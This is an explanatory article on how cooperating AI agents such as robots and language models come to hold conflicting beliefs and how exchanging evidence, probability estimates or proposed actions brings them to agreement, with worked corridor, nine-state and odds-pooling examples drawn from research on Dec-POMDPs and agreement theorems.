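# Communication and knowledge transfer between cooperating AI agents with conflicting beliefs

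## How cooperating agents come to hold conflicting beliefs

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs, called agents, that work towards a shared goal while each decides for itself what to do next. Examples include search-and-rescue robots, warehouse vehicles and teams of language models that split up a task. Because each agent has its own sensors and history, two agents may see the same situation differently, and can then work against each other even though they want the same outcome. The usual remedy is communication. Researchers in distributed computing, economics, robotics and machine learning have studied what agents should tell one another and what effect it has.

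Sharing all information would prevent many conflicts between agents' beliefs, but it is rarely practical. In *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2011) simulated a telephone network in which each agent could observe only its own part of the system. When they had every agent broadcast every change in its state to all the others, the simulation ran out of memory even on the smallest network and lightest load in their experiments. In *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, Kundu, Shimron and colleagues (2024) describe a similar limit for robots, which can often report their actions using little data, while their images and landmark observations are too large to share in full.

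### Beliefs, joint actions and the standard model

An agent's *belief*, in the technical sense, is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has observed and what others have told it. Its *prior* is its belief before it has any evidence. A *private observation* is evidence that only one agent has. A *joint action* is a set of actions, one for each agent, chosen together, as when two people carrying a table agree which of them will walk backwards.

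The standard model of a team of cooperating agents is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it consists of a set of possible states, the probability of starting in each, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities that each joint action leads from one state to another, the probabilities of what the agents then observe, and a single reward for the whole team. At every step the agents act at the same time, each choosing its action based on its own past actions and observations. A solution is a *joint policy*, which gives each agent a rule for choosing an action from its own history.

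Finding the best joint policy is very hard because no agent can judge its own move without considering what its partner would do after each thing the partner might have seen. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 policies over three steps, so a pair of such agents has 16,384 combinations. Over five steps, the pair has more than four billion billion. Amato puts the worst case at roughly doubly exponential growth, compared with exponential growth for a single agent that sees only part of the state.

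### Two robots and a corridor

Suppose two robots have to cross a building through a corridor or by a detour. If both take the corridor, the team gets 10 when it is clear and −20 when it is blocked. If both take the detour, the team gets 4. If they split, it gets −10. The prior chance that the corridor is blocked is 10%. Each robot has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time whether the corridor is clear or blocked, and the two sensors err independently.

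If p is the chance of a blockage, sending both robots down the corridor is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, on average. This is more than the detour's value of 4 as long as p is below 20%. On the prior alone, p is 10% and the corridor is worth 7, so it is clearly the better choice.

Each robot now takes a reading and updates by Bayes' rule:

- After a "clear" reading, p = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%.
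- After a "blocked" reading, p = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.34, or about 20.6%.

A robot that reads "clear" values the corridor at 8.6 and takes it. A robot that reads "blocked" values the corridor at 3.8, just under the detour's 4, and takes the detour. If the two robots get different readings, they take different routes and the team gets −10, although both calculated correctly. In the general mechanism that Kundu and colleagues describe, each robot works out the best joint action given its own belief and then carries out its own part, so the team may execute parts of two incompatible plans. In their illustration, two robots head for the same goal and collide.

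Someone who saw both readings would have had no difficulty. Opposite readings from equally reliable sensors cancel out, the chance of a blockage goes back to 10%, and both robots should take the corridor. The full set of cases looks like this:

| Readings | How often | What the robots do without talking | Average payoff | Chance of blockage on the pooled evidence | Best joint action on the pooled evidence |
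|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "clear" | 45% | Both take the corridor | 9.4 | 2.0% | Corridor (9.4) |
| One of each | 42% | They split | −10 | 10% | Corridor (7) |
| Both "blocked" | 13% | Both take the detour | 4 | 37.7% | Detour (4) |

Averaged over all cases, the silent team earns about 0.6, against 7.7 for a team that pools its readings. More surprisingly, it would have earned 7 by switching both sensors off and always taking the corridor. Private evidence is worth having only if the agents can keep their actions together while they use it. (The calculation assumes that neither robot considers what its partner may have seen; a robot that did so might decide that the two need to talk.)

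### What the robots have in common

The two robots have *common knowledge* of the payoffs, the prior and the reliability of the sensors, but not of the sensor readings. A fact is common knowledge if both robots know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) rank the kinds of knowledge a group can have from weakest to strongest. The weakest is *distributed knowledge*, which is what someone would know if they had all the members' knowledge combined. Next come facts that somebody knows, facts that everybody knows, facts that everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on, with common knowledge as the strongest. Knowledge in this sense is always true, whereas a belief may be mistaken. For beliefs, the counterpart of distributed knowledge is the *pooled evidence*, which is everything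 the agents have observed between them.

An old puzzle shows why it matters what agents know about each other's knowledge. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both children already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew, because he would have seen no mud if her forehead were clean. After the announcement, both answer "no" to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said "yes" at once, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" the second time. If the father had instead told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked it out.

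Some joint actions require common knowledge. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills must attack together or not at all, and their messengers may fail to arrive. *Common knowledge revisited* restates two results of Halpern and Moses. The first is that, under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The second is that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. Taken strictly, these results would rule out much ordinary teamwork. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) suggest that the definition of common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels of knowing what others know, is probably too strong for people, who may manage with two or three levels, or with sufficiently confident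 belief at each level. Planning research in robotics often avoids the problem by assumption. Kundu and colleagues, for instance, assume that every message arrives instantly and without error.

### Three sources of conflicting beliefs

The corridor robots disagree because they have seen different evidence. Kundu and colleagues use the term *inconsistent beliefs* for beliefs about the same state that rest on different histories of actions and observations. Histories can differ because of delays as well as location. In a network like the one Dutta and colleagues simulated, a report of a node's spare bandwidth may be accurate when it is sent but out of date when another agent acts on it. In principle, agents can resolve this kind of conflict by pooling what they have seen, provided that they start from the same prior and interpret the evidence in the same way.

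Agents with the same data may still disagree. Suppose two robots receive the same "blocked" reading, but one thinks the sensor is 60% reliable and the other thinks it is 70% reliable. The more doubtful robot calculates a 14.3% chance of a blockage and drives into the corridor, while its partner goes round. Had both robots trusted the sensor at 70%, the same split could have arisen from one starting with a prior of 9% instead of 10%. Sharing the reading can't resolve the conflict, because both robots already have it and differ in the priors or models they use to interpret it. Most planning work sets this possibility aside. Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, give all agents one known prior, and Kundu and colleagues let every robot know every other robot's sensor model. These assumptions seem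 reasonable for a fleet with a single designer, but less so for agents that meet in the field. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, lists incompatible models and beliefs among the main barriers to agreement, and suggests either making the beliefs more compatible, for instance through greater transparency, or finding ways to keep cooperation from collapsing when they diverge.

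Finally, two agents with the same evidence, prior and model may still arrive at different beliefs. Many robots cannot compute a belief exactly, so they approximate it with a random sample of possible states. Kundu and colleagues note that two robots with identical histories may then hold different beliefs because they drew different samples, and they leave this case to future work. If each corridor robot estimated the 20.6% probability from 1,000 random draws, its estimate would fall below the 20% threshold roughly a third of the time, and two robots with the same single "blocked" reading would choose differently more than 40% of the time. Even robots that compute beliefs exactly need a shared rule for breaking ties when two joint actions have the same value. Kundu and colleagues provide one by numbering the joint actions in advance.

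### Disagreements that are not about beliefs

Agents can also disagree because they have different goals. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', from mixed motives and outright conflict. The distinction matters for communication because a partner with the same goal may send a mistaken message but has no reason to deceive. A Dec-POMDP gives the whole team one reward, so it models pure common interest and does not address what agents should do when they are unsure of each other's goals.

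Differences in risk tolerance are easier to mistake for differences in belief. In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained agents to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding "failure" cells that end the run. Every agent received the same rewards for reaching the goal and the same penalty for entering a failure cell, but each had its own penalties for coming near one, such as 20 points at a distance of one step and 10 at two. Such agents could agree on where the failure cells are and still take different routes. The same can happen at the corridor. A robot that puts the chance of a blockage at 10% will choose the detour if it sets the loss from a blocked corridor above 50 instead of at 20. It has the same belief as its partner but a different threshold, so a new sensor reading will make them choose the same route only if it moves that belief above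 or below both thresholds.

In practice, these causes occur together. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a conflict between two planners inside a single robot, one looking a short way ahead and the other planning the whole route. The robot sets out on a detour, cuts back towards a corner that the short-range planner rates as safe, then turns away again. The paper calls this "belief incoherence", but only some of the causes it lists are differences of belief. They include different weights on risk, time and energy, different planning horizons, different ways of handling uncertainty, and the contrast between recent sensor data and broader, older information. An observer who sees a robot turn towards a detour cannot tell from the turn alone whether the cause is a sensor reading that suggests danger, a pessimistic prior, an unlucky sample or a heavy weight on avoiding collisions. A message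 that corrects one of these may not correct another.

### What a message can carry, and when it has worked

The robot with the "blocked" reading could send its partner the *evidence* ("my sensor reads blocked"), an *opinion* drawn from that evidence, such as a risk estimate ("I put the chance of a blockage at 20.6%"), or an *intention* ("I am taking the detour"). Over a longer period, it could also pass on a *learned skill*, such as a better way of interpreting the sensor. Dafoe and colleagues observe that none of this is trivial even between agents with the same interests, because the receiver needs enough shared background to interpret the message. Communication can also have a cost. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) combined the Dec-POMDP with the economic theory of teams and included this cost among the factors they used to analyse how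 hard a team's problem is.

There are two tests of whether communication has succeeded: do the agents act together, and do they act as the pooled evidence would recommend? Shimron and Indelman give both a formal definition. A team has *action consistency* when all its agents select the same joint action, whether or not their beliefs match. It has *optimal* action consistency when that joint action is also the best one given the full history of everybody's actions and observations. (Their benchmark is the best sequence of actions fixed in advance, without revision as new observations come in.)

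Their example shows how a team can coordinate perfectly and still choose the wrong plan. Two agents are looking for fires on a map. Each has inspected its own cell and found it almost certainly empty, but neither has told the other. Each is therefore confident about its own cell and very unsure about its partner's, so both plan to swap places. They spend the move rechecking each other's cells. Given their pooled evidence, the most uncertain place is a third cell, and both should have gone there.

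The same failure can happen in the corridor example. If the robot with the "blocked" reading announces the detour and its partner simply follows, the team avoids the split but gets 4, when the corridor was worth 7 on average given the pooled evidence. Both tests judge the agents' choice against the evidence, not the actual state of the corridor, so good decisions can still turn out badly. In one such case out of ten the corridor is blocked, and two robots that have pooled everything they know will drive into it together and get −20.

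## How exchanging opinions brings agents to agreement

The corridor robots could solve their problem by telling each other their estimates of the chance of a blockage. If one estimates 4.5% and the other 20.6%, each can infer its partner's reading from its partner's estimate. Both robots then have both readings, so they both arrive at 10% and take the corridor.

A rational agent treats its partner's opinion as evidence of what the partner has seen, rather than averaging the two opinions, which would give about 12.6%. The difference is clearer when both agents have read "blocked". Both announce 20.6% and seem to agree already, but each learns from the other's announcement that there was a second "blocked" reading and moves to 37.7%.

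### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved the founding result on this subject in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither learns what the other has seen.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the agents. They start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule without error. Each knows what the other would observe in every possible state, but not what the other has observed. Their opinions must also be common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than each knowing the other's opinion.

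The proof works by averaging. An agent's evidence sorts the possible states into groups, and the agent knows which group contains the true state but not which state in the group it is. The proof uses the smallest set of states that is commonly known to contain the true state. Each agent's groups lie either entirely inside this set or entirely outside it. If the first agent's probability for an event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, p, in all of that agent's groups inside the set. Otherwise one of the agents would be unsure what the number is, or unsure what the other believes about it, and so on. The event's probability over the whole set is a weighted average of its probabilities in these groups, so it is also p. The same argument applied to the second agent's probability, q, shows that the event's probability over the set is q. If the agents share a prior, the event has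 only one probability over the set, so p equals q. If their priors differ, the event could have a different probability under each prior, so this last step fails.

### Nine states and four announcements

Aumann's theorem describes agents whose opinions are already common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how opinions might become common knowledge. The agents take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each revises its own after hearing the other's. If the number of possible states is finite, they agree after a finite number of announcements.

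Suppose there are nine equally likely states. Agent A knows only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Agent B knows only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each estimates the probability that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so A's initial estimate is 1/3 and B's is 1/2.

| Announcement | What the speaker would have announced in each group | States it rules out | States left |
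|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}; 1/3 in {4, 5, 6}; 0 in {7, 8, 9} | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 1/2 in {1, 2, 3, 4}; 0 in {5, 6} | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}; 1 in {4} | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3} | None | 1 to 3 |

A announces 1/3 twice, but B learns something different each time. The first announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9. Before the second, A hears B announce 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6. If A had initially narrowed the state to {4, 5, 6}, it would now be certain that the state was 4 and would announce 1. Because A announces 1/3 instead, B learns that the state is not 4 and lowers its probability to 1/3.

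The second row also illustrates the averaging argument. Over states 1 to 6, the event has probability 2/6, or 1/3. A's opinion is 1/3 in both of its groups, so it is common knowledge and matches the probability over the whole set. B's opinion is 1/2 in one group and 0 in the other. Weighted by group size, these also average to 1/3, but B's opinion is not yet common knowledge, so the two opinions can still differ.

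Each agent knew the other's opinion before either spoke. A, seeing {1, 2, 3}, knew that B must be seeing {1, 2, 3, 4} and must hold 1/2. B knew that A held 1/3, since A would hold 1/3 in either of the groups that B thought A might be seeing. B did not know that A knew B's opinion, because in state 4 A would have been unsure of it. Neither agent learned a new number from the first two announcements, but the announcements made both opinions common knowledge, as the father's announcement did with what the muddy children could already see.

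The process must end because there are finitely many states to rule out. Once neither agent's announcement rules out any more, both opinions are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. The exchange may appear stuck for a long time before that. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. An observer who saw only these probabilities might conclude that the exchange was useless and stop it too soon.

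### How many messages it takes

A guarantee that depends on the number of states is of little use to a robot with millions of them. In 2005, Scott Aaronson found one that avoids this dependence by requiring only approximate agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports his proof that the estimates of two Bayesian agents with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of the order of 1/(ε²δ). For estimates within 10 percentage points of each other nine times out of ten, 1/(ε²δ) is 1,000. Halving the permitted gap quadruples it.

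Even when agents need few messages to agree, the computation may be infeasible in a large problem, because each agent has to calculate correct probabilities given everything it has seen and heard. Aaronson gave a procedure in which agents instead draw samples from those probabilities, but the number of draws grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε, and each draw may be hard to compute.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

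Collina and colleagues replace the perfect Bayesian with an agent that only has to be right on average, in a particular sense. In their set-up, two agents face a new case every day, and each sees different evidence. They take turns announcing predictions until the predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. Collina and colleagues require *conversation calibration*, which applies this test separately to each round of the conversation and each value of the partner's last prediction. Suppose a robot's partner has just put the chance that the corridor is blocked at 10%, and the robot replies with 30%. Over all the days on which the same exchange occurred in the same round, the corridor must have been blocked 30% of the time. A Bayesian with a correct prior would pass this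 test and much harder ones that took the whole conversation into account. An agent without a prior can also pass it by using the record of outcomes to correct its predictions.

This is enough to force agreement. On the days in the example, the reply of 30% has a lower average squared error than the partner's 10%, by (0.3 − 0.1)², or 0.04. Whenever two successive predictions differ by more than ε, the later one's average squared error is lower by at least ε². As long as a share δ of all conversations is still going, each round therefore cuts the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. This can happen for only a limited number of rounds, because the error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0. Allowing for imperfect calibration, Collina and colleagues prove that the agents agree within 2/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of days. The final predictions are also more accurate,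 on average, than either agent's first ones, and they improve more when conversations are longer.

The proof for the procedure that Collina and colleagues analyse requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, which is a billion for the same 10% tolerances, before counting constants. That many days is sufficient, but a real pair may need far fewer. Even so, the procedure suits a diagnostic program that sees patients every day better than a robot on its first search. For a single conversation, the theory again assumes Bayesian agents with a correct, shared prior.

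The same procedure can turn any existing prediction model into an agent that passes the test. The model makes the first prediction of the day as usual. After that, a simple forecasting routine chooses each reply based on how past days turned out when the partner made a similar prediction in the same round, without going back to the day's evidence. An agent built this way can reach agreement and improve on its first prediction without sharing everything it knows.

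In another version, the agents exchange recommendations instead of numbers. Each announces only the action it considers best, such as "both take the corridor". For every combination of its own recommendation and its partner's preceding one, an agent's predictions must be right on average over the days on which that combination occurred. With two routes to choose from, this means checking four combinations per round. The agents agree once each considers the other's recommendation to be within ε of its own best, on a scale of value from 0 to 1. This takes at most 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds, or 101 for the tolerances above, compared with 2,000 when they exchange numbers. The two values of ε measure different things, so this comparison is loose. The bound is lower because each unresolved disagreement raises the value of the recommended action by at least ε, whereas with numbers it lowers the error by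 only ε².

Under this definition, two robots can agree while still recommending different routes, provided each thinks the other's route is nearly as good as its own. This isn't a problem for a doctor consulting a program, who can pick either recommendation, but it is for a team that must act together. The corridor robots would split up and lose 10 unless they also had a rule such as "carry out the last proposal made".

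The results extend to groups of n agents, which need at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds to agree if one agent acts as a hub and it and each of the others are conversation-calibrated with each other. Collina and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might explain why language models that debate a question converge on an answer. However, those models exchange prose, and nobody has shown that they meet the calibration condition.

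### Many agents, many tasks and no common prior

Collina and colleagues use repeated feedback instead of a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies agreement between people and AI systems when they have neither. He thinks they cannot be expected to share a prior on every task.

In his model, N agents have to agree on M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a quantity between 0 and 1, which each agent estimates using its own prior for that task. The protocol works like the nine-state conversation. One agent sends a message that depends on what it knows, such as its current estimate. The listener rules out every state in which the sender would have sent a different message, then replies, and the sender uses the reply to rule out states in the same way. They stop when, on every task, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability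 above 1 − δ.

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two agents and one task, Nayebi's bound shrinks to D + 1/(ε²δ²). It differs from Aaronson's bound mainly in D, the number of states the task can have. A task described by 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states, and every extra feature doubles the number. Agents with a common prior can ignore this, but agents without one may have to rule out states one by one until their priors matter little. Doubling the number of agents, N, multiplies the second term of the full bound by 128. This is partly because every pair has to agree, so Nayebi allows each pair a failure risk of only δ/N² to keep the overall risk at δ.

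Nayebi also proves lower bounds, since an upper bound does not rule out a protocol that needs fewer messages. He concludes from them that no protocol can avoid the slowdown when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. These results assume agents with unlimited computing power and noise-free messages. With limited computing power and noisy messages, agents can still agree with high probability, but the time they need grows exponentially in the number of states, agents and tasks. Nayebi sees more hope where agents can avoid the full space of states or have a coordination mechanism that scales.

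Messages of this kind can only rule out states, and sometimes no more states can be ruled out. For example, the corridor robots that share a "blocked" reading but start from priors of 9% and 10% can already work out each other's estimates, so announcing them rules out nothing. Nayebi's guarantee therefore seems to depend on the agents being able to narrow down the state together. Where they cannot, their priors stay different, and they may have to bargain over the plan instead.

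### When agreement falls short of the pooled evidence

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that agents can agree without reaching the answer that their pooled evidence supports, but that this is rare. With probability 1, exchanging opinions leads in one step to the same result as exchanging the information directly. In the nine-state example, the agents do reach the answer that their pooled evidence supports. Combining {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4} leaves states 1 to 3, and the event has probability 1/3.

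Different evidence usually produces different probabilities, so one announcement reveals what the speaker has seen. The nine-state conversation took so long only because the states were equally likely, which gave A the same probability, 1/3, in two of its groups. If state 5 had been slightly more likely than the others, A's first announcement would have shown which group contained the true state.

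When an agent states its opinion as a number, the listener can learn the evidence behind it only by receiving the exact number and working out what evidence would produce it. Rounding the number can hide the difference between two pieces of evidence. Announcing only an action hides much more, because many different observations may favour the same action.

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, measure how much a team can lose this way. They study agents that share a reward and a known prior and announce the actions they consider best. They compare the result with the task's *communication complexity*, the fewest bits with which any protocol would let the team always choose the best action.

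In a simple version of their main example, two agents each hold a random digit from 0 to 9, and the team has to name the last digit of the sum. Whatever digit an agent holds, all ten answers are equally likely, but the team earns slightly more for a correct answer of 0, so both agents propose 0 and never change their answer. They agree from the start but are right only one time in ten. If they told each other their digits, they would always be right.

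More talking would not help these two agents, because their proposals never reveal anything. In other tasks, agents agree at first and later change their minds. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore define *lasting agreement* as the point at which no further round of proposals could change what anyone recommends. They prove that, when rewards are never negative, two agents in lasting agreement earn at least 2^(−CC/2) of the best possible reward, where CC is the communication complexity. This is half for a task that needs 2 bits and about 3% for one that needs 10. The digit example shows that this guarantee cannot be much improved. The guarantee gets weaker as more agents share the information, falling to about 0.2% for ten agents and a 10-bit task.

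Lasting agreement may also take a very long time. Suppose two agents each receive a number from 1 to 1,000. The numbers are either equal or adjacent, and the agents have to decide which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each adjacent pair. An agent with 500 knows its partner has 499, 500 or 501, so it puts the chance that the numbers are equal at 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and proposes "different". Only an agent with 1 or 1,000 proposes "equal", because its number has just one neighbour and the chance is therefore 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

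In most cases, then, both agents propose "different" in the first round. If they stop there, they are wrong about 43% of the time. If they continue, each has learned only that the other's number is not 1 or 1,000, so the process repeats with 2 and 999 as the ends of the range. The range takes about 250 rounds on average to shrink to one of the agents' numbers. The agents could instead have found the answer by each sending a single bit for whether its number was odd or even, because numbers that differ by at most one are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even. This is consistent with the fast bounds of Aaronson and of Collina and colleagues, which count the rounds until agents first agree.

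Several known conditions prevent such failures. In a 2023 result cited by Bedaywi and colleagues, Frongillo and co-authors proved that agreement implies accuracy when the agents' information satisfies a condition called *rectangle substitutes*. Roughly, two pieces of information are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already has the other. A second thermometer reading is a substitute for the first. The two digits are the opposite, because each is useless without the other. A related result by Kong and Schoenebeck assumes that the agents' observations are independent given the true state, as the corridor robots' sensor readings are.

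A more general condition, *weak learnability*, requires that whenever no single fixed action does well enough, at least one agent can beat the best fixed action by some minimum amount using only its own evidence. If this holds at every stage of the conversation, each round of proposals raises the team's expected reward by at least that amount until it is close to the maximum. The digit task doesn't meet this condition even at the start, because neither agent alone can do better than always answering 0.

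Bedaywi and colleagues show that weak learnability, the condition that guarantees exchanging proposals will work, also implies low communication complexity, which means some short protocol would work too. They offer a protocol that does not rely on agreement. Before the task begins, a program sorts each agent's possible observations into overlapping sets, chosen so that knowing the sets is nearly as good for the decision as knowing the observations. Each agent then reports which sets its observation belongs to. The number of bits sent does not depend on how many observations are possible, so the method suits agents with rich sensors and simple choices. The number of bits does grow exponentially with the communication complexity, and they prove that, unless P = NP, no method that runs in reasonable time can avoid such growth in the worst case if it must find perfect decisions.

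## Sending evidence, risk estimates or proposed actions

A robot that has to act soon may have time to send only one short message, containing its evidence, its estimate of the risk or the action it proposes. An estimate is often the most convenient, because a single number uses little bandwidth and robots with different sensors can all read it. The receiver must then combine the number with its own estimate, and the obvious ways of doing this are wrong.

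### Combining two risk estimates

Suppose the prior probability that a corridor is blocked is 10%. Two robots using separate sensors now estimate it at 30% and 40%. Since each robot found evidence that made a blockage more likely, their combined evidence should push the probability above 40%. Averaging the two estimates would give only 35%.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9, 30% is 3/7 and 40% is 2/3. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the corridor is blocked than if it is clear. The first robot's odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, so its evidence had a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9. The second robot's odds rose from 1/9 to 2/3, so its evidence had a ratio of 6. If the sensors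 err independently, the ratios multiply, and the combined odds are 1/9 × 27/7 × 6 = 18/7, or a probability of 72%.

The receiver can get the same answer directly from the two reports:

combined odds = (odds from report 1 × odds from report 2) / prior odds.

The division is necessary because each report already includes the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice. Without the division, the odds come to 2/7 and the probability to 22%, which is lower than either robot's estimate. Omitting the division makes no difference when the prior is 50%, since the prior odds are then 1. With more than two reports, the receiver divides by the prior odds once for every report after the first.

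The choice of method can change what the team does. Suppose the detour becomes the better route when the chance of a blockage reaches 20%. Two robots with weaker sensors might each report a 15% chance. If they averaged their reports, they would drive into the corridor. Combining the reports correctly gives 21.9%, so both robots should take the detour.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a study of how to combine forecasts, explains that the logarithm of the odds is a natural unit for the strength of evidence because each new piece adds to the total. Averaging the forecasters' log-odds gives the opinion of an imaginary forecaster who received evidence of average strength. Adding up the evidence instead uses all of it, which is right when each forecaster has seen something different.

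*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists three conditions for the formula to be correct: both reports are calibrated, both agents started from the same prior, and their observations are independent given the true state. In *Bayesian group belief* (2010), Dietrich proves that agents with independent information can do without a common prior by sending just their priors and current probabilities, however complicated the evidence behind them. The receiver divides each agent's current odds by its prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio.

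### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence is the condition that robots are most likely to break without noticing. Suppose both robots report 30% based on the same sensor. There is only one piece of evidence, so the right answer is still 30%, but the formula counts it twice and gives 62%.

| Method | 30% and 40% from separate sensors | 30% and 30% from one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 35% | 30% |
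| Multiply the odds | 22% | 16% |
| Multiply the odds, divide by the prior odds | 72% | 62% |
| Correct answer | 72% | 30% |

Averaging estimates is right when they rest on the same evidence, but not when they rest on separate evidence. It is impossible to tell which case applies from the numbers alone, so the receiver also needs to know where each estimate came from.

Agents often have some of their evidence in common. If they know which part, they can correct for it by dividing by the odds that the common evidence alone would support, instead of by the original prior odds. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested this with language models. Three agents estimated the probability that a machine was faulty, starting from a prior of 50%. Each had a private sensor that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the result of one inspection.

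Suppose the inspection is 75% reliable and indicates a fault, but only one of the three private sensors does. The agents then estimate the probability of a fault at 87.5%, 56% and 56%. Multiplying their odds gives 92%, because it counts the inspection three times. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, so dividing the combined odds by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives the correct probability of 56%.

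Chu and Shen scored the forecasts by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecaster that is certain and right scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.693. With two versions of the Qwen3.5 language model, the corrected formula reproduced the exact answer in all 32 possible cases and averaged 0.440. Averaging the probabilities scored 0.514, and multiplying the odds without the correction scored 0.560. When agents don't know how much evidence they share, averaging may therefore be safer than using a formula based on a wrong assumption about it.

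Double counting gets worse when agents repeat the exchange. Suppose two robots are looking for a person who is in one of two rooms, and both start with a 60% prior that the person is in the left room. If each treats the other's 60% as new evidence, both move to 69%. After a second exchange they are at 84%, and after a third at 96%, although neither has looked into either room.

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that produced this kind of echo chamber. The agents used active inference, meaning that each had a probabilistic model of the world and chose actions it expected to be informative or to lead to outcomes it preferred. They searched a network of locations for an object, using sensors that were right 80% of the time. At each step, they sent one another their current beliefs about the object's location and treated the beliefs they received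 as observations.

In one run, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. The experimenters kept them from moving, so they could not gather evidence about those locations, but their confidence in both still grew. In another run, four agents started with a strong belief in location 1, which was wrong. All of them eventually went there and failed to see the object several times. They never ruled the location out, because the others' beliefs outweighed their own observations. Çatal and colleagues call this second failure "self-doubt".

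As a remedy, Çatal and colleagues propose *likelihood sharing*, in which an agent sends only what its latest observation contributes and leaves out its prior. In the corridor, a robot whose 70%-reliable sensor reads "blocked" would send the likelihood ratio of 7/3 instead of its estimate of 20.6%. When they reran the simulations this way, both failures disappeared.

Over all combinations of starting positions and object locations, with five runs of each, however, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared their full beliefs. Both did better than agents that did not communicate. The experimenters had chosen the starting beliefs in the two failed runs to cause problems, and the average results suggest that such problems were uncommon in this task or did little harm. Sharing likelihoods can also still lead to double counting. If one robot sends an observation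 to two others, and one of those forwards it to the other, the robot that receives both copies may count the observation twice. A label identifying the original observation would let it discard the second copy.

### What a probability leaves out

Even an accurate estimate can be useless. Chu and Shen give the example of a customer who has ordered a cable with one of two equally common connectors. One agent knows which connector the customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it has seen, so the agents learn nothing by exchanging estimates. They could settle the question by exchanging the connector types instead.

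The agents that had to add two digits failed in a similar way, but they sent only proposed answers. The connector agents send exact probabilities and do no better, because neither piece of evidence is informative until someone combines it with the other.

Chu and Shen measure this effect with a quantity they call the *reporting loss*:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, U is all their private evidence and P is the set of their exact probability reports. H is the conditional entropy, the lowest average log loss that any forecaster could achieve with the information after the bar. The reporting loss is therefore the extra average log loss an ideal forecaster incurs by getting the reports instead of the evidence. It equals the last term, the mutual information, which measures how much someone who already had the reports would still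 learn about the outcome from the evidence.

For the connectors, the best forecast from the reports is always 50%, which scores 0.693, while the best forecast from the evidence scores 0. The reporting loss is therefore 0.693, the largest possible for a yes-or-no question. For the corridor robots, the reporting loss is zero because their sensors err independently, so the formula for combining odds recovers everything relevant. Better calibration cannot reduce the reporting loss, which is already defined for perfect reports.

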